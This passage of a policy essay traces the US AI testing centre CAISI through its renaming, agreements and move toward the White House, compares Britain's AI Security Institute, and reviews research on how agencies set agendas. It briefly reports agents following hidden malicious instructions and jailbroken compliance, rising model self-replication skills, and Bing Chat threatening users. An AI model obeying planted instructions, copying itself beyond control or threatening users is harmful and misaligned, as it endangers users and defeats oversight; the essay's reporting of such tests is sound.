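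No court decided the question. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the bureau never finalized the rule. Section 705 does not depend on Biden's order, so a later president could ask for the same reports, provided Congress keeps renewing the act. For now, the Commerce Department learns about unreleased models only from companies that cooperate voluntarily.

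### From safety to security

Kelly left in February 2025. That month Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In March, Wired reported that NIST had told its research partners to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their agreed tasks and to work on reducing "ideological bias".

Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He said that people had used regulation and censorship "under the guise of national security". Yet his department also made national security the centre's new purpose, telling it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The department's examples included cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of human control.

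The centre kept its voluntary agreements and much of its testing. Republicans had associated the word "safety" with Biden and with efforts to control what chatbots say, but few of them objected to testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The word "standards" in the new name also reassured the industry, because NIST's standards are voluntary. The centre became the companies' main point of contact in the government, which spared them from dealing with several agencies at once. The companies' support may have mattered as much as the new name.

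CAISI's published work also changed. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, twelve times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In 2026 the centre compared a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with its rivals on tests including cybersecurity, coding and mathematics. These reports were useful to buyers and caused no trouble for American developers.

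### More agreements and fewer reports

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements allowed testing on classified systems, and experts from other agencies could take part through a task force the institute had set up in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering advance clearance for new models.

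Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but called off the signing, reportedly after hearing from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and technology executives (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), cut the proposed period of early government access from 90 days to 30. Developers may decline to give any access, and the order bars using its provisions on frontier models to create a licensing requirement.

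The order gave the leading role to agencies outside the Commerce Department. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency were to design secret tests of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered". The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only consulted. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected CAISI to play a meaningful part anyway because so much of the government's expertise was there.

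| | CAISI's testing agreements | Export-control bureau's proposal | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | These, and abilities linked to loss of control | Cyberattacks |
| What the government would learn | Results of its own tests | Companies' training plans, security measures and test results | Results of secret tests, with up to 30 days' early access |
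| Can a company refuse? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Five developers had signed by May 2026 | Never made final | Testing framework due by August 2026 |

About a week after the order, the federal government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new public model. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic." CAISI's agreements gave it no power to impose such a ban. Sacks warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the president's strategy of staying ahead of China, according to Axios (2026). Framing the testing as a national security matter had kept it going, but the same framing could also justify far stronger measures than the industry wanted.

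Later in June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). He argued that the country would need more capacity to evaluate frontier AI as more industries adopted it. There are good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model helped make a pathogen could be dangerous. But they do not justify withholding every result. The institute published the overall findings of its 2024 tests without giving attackers much help.

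### The move towards the White House

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The first served only days in April. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's head, Arvind Raman, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

On 29 September, the day leading developers signed their voluntary commitments, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He said it would coordinate the government's work on the technology but did not say what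 powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

The task force was to put the companies' commitments into practice, and Clayton might let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards (Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Clayton chaired the SEC in Trump's first term, and American stockbrokers already have such a body. But securities law requires most brokers to join it and lets the SEC reject its rules. Without a similar statute, an AI developer could ignore the standards or leave the body, and competitors that agreed to slow down together might break competition law.

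The main change for the testers was who directed them. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The same report said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre, so the shift began well before the Force existed.

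In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) cited two former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent head, was not publishing its research, and received $10 million a year. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings the industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but the critics' fear is harder to check while the centre publishes nothing, because outsiders cannot tell whether a model did well in its tests or officials withheld a bad result.

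### Britain's institute

Like CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory powers and changed its name in 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". It grew out of a task force that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023 with £100 million, and the Labour government elected in 2024 kept the institute. The Associated Press puts its current budget at about eight times CAISI's.

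When ministers renamed the institute, they said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, much as the Trump administration later narrowed CAISI's work. But they kept loss of control within its remit. In July 2025 the institute and its partners announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. That December it published results from two years of testing, including tests of some skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. The best models' success rate on these tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. An institute could therefore drop "safety" from its name and still study the subject, but American officials chose a narrower list of risks.

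The British institute has also had trouble getting access. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most leading developers had not yet let the institute test models before release. Access improved later, partly through joint work with the Americans, but companies still decide what to share.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a British system in which existing regulators oversee the uses of AI but nobody regulates the development of frontier models. Labour had promised to fill this gap but had not done so when the paper was written, and Parliament has still not passed a law to fill it. The paper proposes a flexible regulator for the most advanced developers. Britain's experience suggests that money and steady political support can give a testing institute a broader programme and a public record, but they have not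 given Britain's institute the power to delay a dangerous model.

### How much evidence to require

The Commerce Department took one side of a wider argument when it told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable" risks. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, and said policy should rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that new rules should wait until researchers understand the marginal risk, the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems. For example, restricting a chatbot achieves little if a search engine already gives a would-be poisoner the same help.

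Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too strict a standard of evidence can prevent that evidence from appearing. Developers hold much of it and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues also argue that a good safety record is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen, giving the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. They note that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies once called for more research to delay regulation.

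The historical argument is weaker than it looks because its examples are mostly warnings that proved right. In the 1970s, many biologists feared that moving genes between organisms might create new diseases. The American government imposed strict laboratory rules in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as experiments showed the danger was smaller than feared. The Challenger example is also mixed evidence. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and warned against the launch, so the disaster happened partly because managers disregarded evidence they already had.

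Casper and colleagues make a stronger point when they separate substantive regulation, which limits what companies may build or sell, from process regulation, which makes them document their work and let others check it. Process regulation produces evidence, so it makes little sense to demand full evidence before adopting it. Some of their opponents nearly agree. Seventeen academics led by Rishi Bommasani asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and they also favoured incident reporting. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the seventeen had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The article should have disclosed them, but the omission does not make the distinction wrong. Newsom himself signed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

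The export-control bureau proposed process regulation, so the usual objection about evidence hardly applied. Opponents could still argue that reporting is often the first step towards licensing, as swap dealers suspected Brooksley Born's questions were in 1998, and that the amount of computing used in training is a crude guide to danger. But the burden would have been small, since the rule would have required reports from at most fifteen companies, which already had most of the information.

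Officials waited for a demonstration before acting on cyberattacks. By the spring of 2026, AI models had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and Google had identified an attacker using a technique that AI had developed. Trump signed his order within weeks. Waiting is tolerable when the first demonstration does limited damage, as the Hugging Face break-in did, but the first clear demonstration of an engineered disease might be an epidemic.

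Laboratory tests can measure what a model is able to do before anyone uses it to cause harm. They can also settle some disputes over marginal risk if testers compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Members of Congress need to see such results to judge whether a risk is demonstrable, but most of CAISI's results are now unavailable to them.

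## What studies of many agencies show about who sets the agenda

Outsiders cannot see most of CAISI's test results, and even less of officials' internal warnings that nobody took up. Historians write about Brooksley Born because the 2008 crisis made her questions look prescient and she ran an agency whose disputes left written records. An analyst who wrote a good memo in the same year and heard nothing back will probably never appear in a history. Few people remember officials who warned of dangers that never appeared, either.

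This selection bias can make a trait look decisive when it made no difference. Suppose 100 officials try to raise a new risk, 80 of them are persistent, and one in ten succeeds, purely because of good timing. About eight of the ten who succeed will be persistent, and a historian who studies only those ten may credit persistence. Counting the 72 persistent officials who failed would correct the mistake, but only if someone had recorded them.

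### Petitions that failed

Rulemaking petitions leave a record even when agencies refuse or ignore them, so failed attempts can be studied too. Walters (2019), in *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda*, collected 290 petitions filed with three agencies between 2000 and 2016. NHTSA received 160, the Food Safety and Inspection Service, which inspects meat and poultry, 90, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission 40. By the end of the period the agencies had answered 175, granted 63 and turned 40 into final rules. Half of the answers took longer than 573 days, and the slowest took more than ten years.

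| Who petitioned | Share of petitions | Wanted new or stricter rules | Chance of a grant, once answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single companies | 34% | 44% | 34% |
| Public interest groups | 27% | 94% | 34% |
| Trade associations | 25% | 42% | 52% |
| Individuals | 14% | 71% | 20% |

Agencies granted 41% of the petitions they answered from companies and trade associations, and 28% of those they answered from everyone else. Trade associations account for most of that difference, since individual companies succeeded about as often as public interest groups. Public interest groups got their petitions granted faster than anyone else.

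The content of a request mattered at least as much as who sent it. Among petitioners of the same type, Walters found that asking to loosen a rule raised the chance that an agency would grant the petition by about 17 percentage points, while asking for a significant policy change lowered it by 20. The typical successful petition proposed a small technical correction that made an existing rule easier to follow. Walters takes this as evidence that agencies stay independent of business and use petitions to fix their own rules.

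People who want an agency to take up a new danger usually ask for a demanding new rule. When individuals or public interest groups made such requests, the agencies granted about 16%, compared with 22% of all petitions. The 1999 greenhouse gas petition was one of these requests, and Walters regards its success in court as an exception. Individuals sometimes succeeded. In January 2000 Justine May asked NHTSA to make manufacturers state how much weight a recreational vehicle could carry, because the tyres on hers kept blowing out under the load of its built-in appliances. The agency issued a rule nearly eight years later.

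Walters's figures may understate the influence of business, because a company that gets what it wants in a phone call has no reason to file a petition. Walters cites a study of the EPA's rules on hazardous air pollutants by Wendy Wagner and two colleagues, which found that companies contacted the agency informally at least 170 times as often as public interest groups did before it published a proposal. Some of the 115 unanswered petitions may have received replies after 2016. Walters had to leave out the EPA, where ambitious requests may matter most, because it keeps no complete record of its petitions. When an agency grants a petition, the petitioner may not have changed anyone's mind, since officials sometimes invite petitions for things they already want to do.

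### Where finished rules came from

William West and Connor Raso traced a sample of finished rules from across the federal government back to what prompted them. The Regulatory Review reports that Congress had required about a third of the rules through specific requests and deadlines, while Walters puts the share compelled by statutes or court orders at about half. The court orders may explain the difference. Most of the remaining rules were minor amendments that grew out of routine contact between agency staff and the businesses they regulate. An official worried about a risk that no statute names has to compete with these amendments for the agency's time.

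Who sets the agenda varies between agencies. About half of the Federal Communications Commission's rulemakings began with a petition, according to a study by David Nixon that Walters summarises. *Reading Between the Lines*, a graduate essay published by the Mercatus Center, traces all 162 rules that the Federal Railroad Administration issued from 1980 to 2015. It concludes that Congress took an active part in the discretionary rules but did not dominate them.

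Nixon started from petitions, but the other studies start from rules that agencies issued. These can show who prompted those rules, but they leave out every idea that an agency dropped, so they have the same bias as the famous cases. The government's published list of planned rules is an imperfect substitute, because Nou and Stiglitz, in *Strategic Rulemaking Disclosure*, find signs that agencies choose strategically what to put on it.

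### Congress, the White House, courts and staff

In November 2014, Cary Coglianese and Daniel Walters held a workshop where about thirty scholars, practitioners and officials discussed who influences agencies' priorities. According to The Regulatory Review, they described many competing influences, with none in control. Congress sets deadlines and attaches conditions to spending bills, as it did when it stopped Born's agency from writing rules on swaps. The White House reviews proposals before publication. Informal pressure matters too. Participants expected agencies to change their priorities because Republicans had just won both houses of Congress, even though no new law had passed yet.

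Appointees and career staff also bring their own "big ideas", as one workshop speaker put it. Experienced insiders at the workshop believed this, but nobody there measured how often such an idea becomes a rule. In their later article, Coglianese and Walters say scholars have barely studied agenda-setting, and they mostly offer concepts for studying it rather than estimates of anyone's influence.

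Officials keep some control over a rule's timing even when Congress sets a deadline. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, examined every rule with a statutory deadline on the government's published list from 1995 to 2012. They argue that delay depends partly on management, including the agency's capacity to do the work.

Courts mostly require agencies to answer petitions, and agencies may still refuse them. The Natural Resources Defense Council petitioned the EPA in 2007 to ban chlorpyrifos, a pesticide that researchers had linked to brain damage in children. In 2015 a federal appeals court called the EPA's delay in responding "egregious" and ordered a decision. The EPA, by then under new leadership, refused the petition in 2017. Walters notes that lawsuits over petitions are uncommon.

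### The NASA staff who reread a policy

Research on policy entrepreneurs looks more closely at individuals, but it consists largely of case studies. Torres and Fowler (2022), in *Creatively interpreting policy to move science forward*, review this literature and find broad agreement on what policy entrepreneurs do. These people define a problem in terms that appeal to others, build a team and demonstrate that their idea works. Those inside agencies tend to work steadily for years through networks of other officials, whereas outside campaigners may rush to use a policy window. In 2021 two leading scholars in the field, Evangelia Petridou and Michael Mintrom, were still calling for research on when policy entrepreneurs bring about large changes, a question that descriptions of successful people's habits cannot answer.

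Torres and Fowler's own case is NASA, which in 2013 asked for ideas on involving the public in its plans to detect asteroids and capture one. Staff expected proposals for prizes or for volunteers to help with observations. A network of universities and science museums instead proposed that ordinary citizens read background papers, question experts and give their views on the programme before NASA settled its design. NASA had traditionally told the public about decisions after making them, and its managers worried about upsetting plans that the White House and Congress had already approved.

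A few mid-level employees persuaded the agency to try it, and Torres and Fowler identify three tactics.

- They met senior managers one at a time with a rough draft that each could amend, and went last to those most likely to object, who then found it harder to refuse.
- They presented the idea as an extension of existing policy, citing a White House memo that encouraged agencies to involve the public through prizes and challenges.
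- They kept control of the work by choosing a cooperative agreement, which gave NASA staff a substantial part in it, over an ordinary contract.

They also announced the project quietly on NASA's website to avoid alarming the communications office. Citizens' forums took place in Phoenix and Boston in November 2014.

The evidence is twelve interviews from 2019, about five years after the forums. Only five were with NASA employees, and four of those had worked on the project. Managers who might have explained why they approved the project either did not reply or had had little to do with it. The study gives a convincing account of how the staff remember getting approval, but it cannot show that their tactics won the approval, because nobody compared the project with one that used the same tactics and failed. Torres and Fowler did not examine whether the forums changed NASA's plans.

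The stakes were also low because the project imposed nothing on any company. Born might have done better with private meetings and a draft her colleagues could amend, but the dealers would still have had billions of dollars and the Treasury's support. The second tactic probably applies more widely. NHTSA's lawyers used an old reporting clause to learn about automated cars, and the FTC's staff treated privacy as a matter of honest dealing.

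Working quietly around a communications office also raises a question of accountability. The public administration scholar Larry Terry argued that officials should protect their institutions rather than act like entrepreneurs, partly because some changes are hard to reverse. The methods of NASA's staff are easy to approve of because the staff wanted more public involvement, but an official could use the same methods to spare an industry from scrutiny.

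### Persons and organisations

In *Bureaucracies and Policy Ideas*, the political scientist Tobias Bach (2021) reviews research on government departments, much of it European, and concludes that the organisation people work in explains their policy ideas better than personal conviction does. Few officials arrive with strong views on the subjects they will handle. Their unit directs their attention to certain problems, puts them in touch with certain interest groups and teaches them which solutions are considered sensible.

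One of Bach's examples comes close to an experiment. When the European Commission moved a unit from one department to another, the unit's priorities and its dealings with interest groups changed. If most of the staff stayed the same, their personal beliefs can hardly explain the change.

Bach also cites a comparison of tax policy in New Zealand and Ireland. New Zealand's finance officials were mostly specialised economists, hired through open competition, and they pressed ministers for market-oriented reform. Ireland relied on generalists who tended to wait for instructions. Training mattered in New Zealand because many people with the same training worked in one place. The EPA's lead study fits this pattern because it came from an office whose job was to compare costs and benefits.

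Departments usually coordinate by having one unit draft a proposal while the others check it for damage to their own interests. The drafting unit's view tends to prevail, and if a problem isn't clearly one unit's responsibility, there may be no proposal to address it. An official can still use this system by getting a problem assigned to a sympathetic office, so Bach's explanation leaves individuals some influence.

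Bach acknowledges that many of the studies chose cases in which officials' ideas had prevailed. The review also deals mainly with career staff and the origin of their ideas, and less with what a new agency head can start or stop, which mattered a great deal in the American cases.

In *Heuristic Agenda Closure in Administrative Government* (2025), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter suggests that agencies may overlook unfamiliar risks because legislators who hand a subject to an agency are handing it to people with a narrower range of methods and advisers. Before 2007, for example, financial regulators welcomed arguments for financial innovation and used models that left out the cost of a crisis. After the crisis, when agencies wrote hundreds of rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, large financial companies dominated both the written comments and the private meetings.

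Carpenter calls the essay preliminary and says he selected examples of possible failure, so it offers a hypothesis but no estimate of how often agencies are too narrow. Born's case suggests the opposite problem, because her agency wanted to ask broad questions about swaps and Congress stopped it. Narrowness may also be useful, since a car-safety agency that took up every new worry would have less time for car safety.

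### Separating the person from the moment

To measure an official's influence, researchers need cases in which the official changes and the circumstances do not. The closest are departures for reasons unrelated to the risk being studied. Anne Gorsuch resigned from the EPA for reasons unrelated to lead, but new findings on lead in children's blood arrived within months of her resignation, so her case alone cannot separate her successor's influence from that of the data. With a few hundred departures through retirement, illness or unrelated scandal, researchers could compare the risks those officials had championed with similar risks whose champions stayed. If work stalled much more often when the champion left, that would show that individual officials mattered.

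Researchers can also compare agencies that face the same risk under the same law. In March 2023 every national privacy authority in the EU could apply the GDPR to ChatGPT, but only Italy's restricted it. The timing was the same for all of them, so it cannot explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the Italian authority's president, Pasquale Stanzione, was willing to act, but the rule that let him sign the order alone or the authority's recent experience with the chatbot Replika might also explain it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need many such cases, including some in which an authority with the same rules had a more cautious president.

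Researchers can also follow one person through several posts. While at the Treasury, Gary Gensler supported the law that freed swaps from regulation. He later wrote strict rules for them at the CFTC, after Congress had reversed itself, but failed to finish his conflict-of-interest rule at the SEC. His skill presumably did not decline between the two commissions, so his record suggests that legal power and timing mattered more. His change of mind on swaps fits Bach's view that people adopt the outlook of their office, though the 2008 crisis also changed many minds.

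These comparisons would still be biased towards success unless researchers could also find the attempts that failed. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended in 1986 and again in 2014 that agencies keep public files of the petitions they receive. No equivalent exists for proposals from an agency's own staff. An agency could record each proposal's date, its author's office and the reason for dropping it, then open the file to researchers after ten or fifteen years. If the file were public immediately, staff would probably stop writing down their ideas for fear that the press would report the rejected ones.
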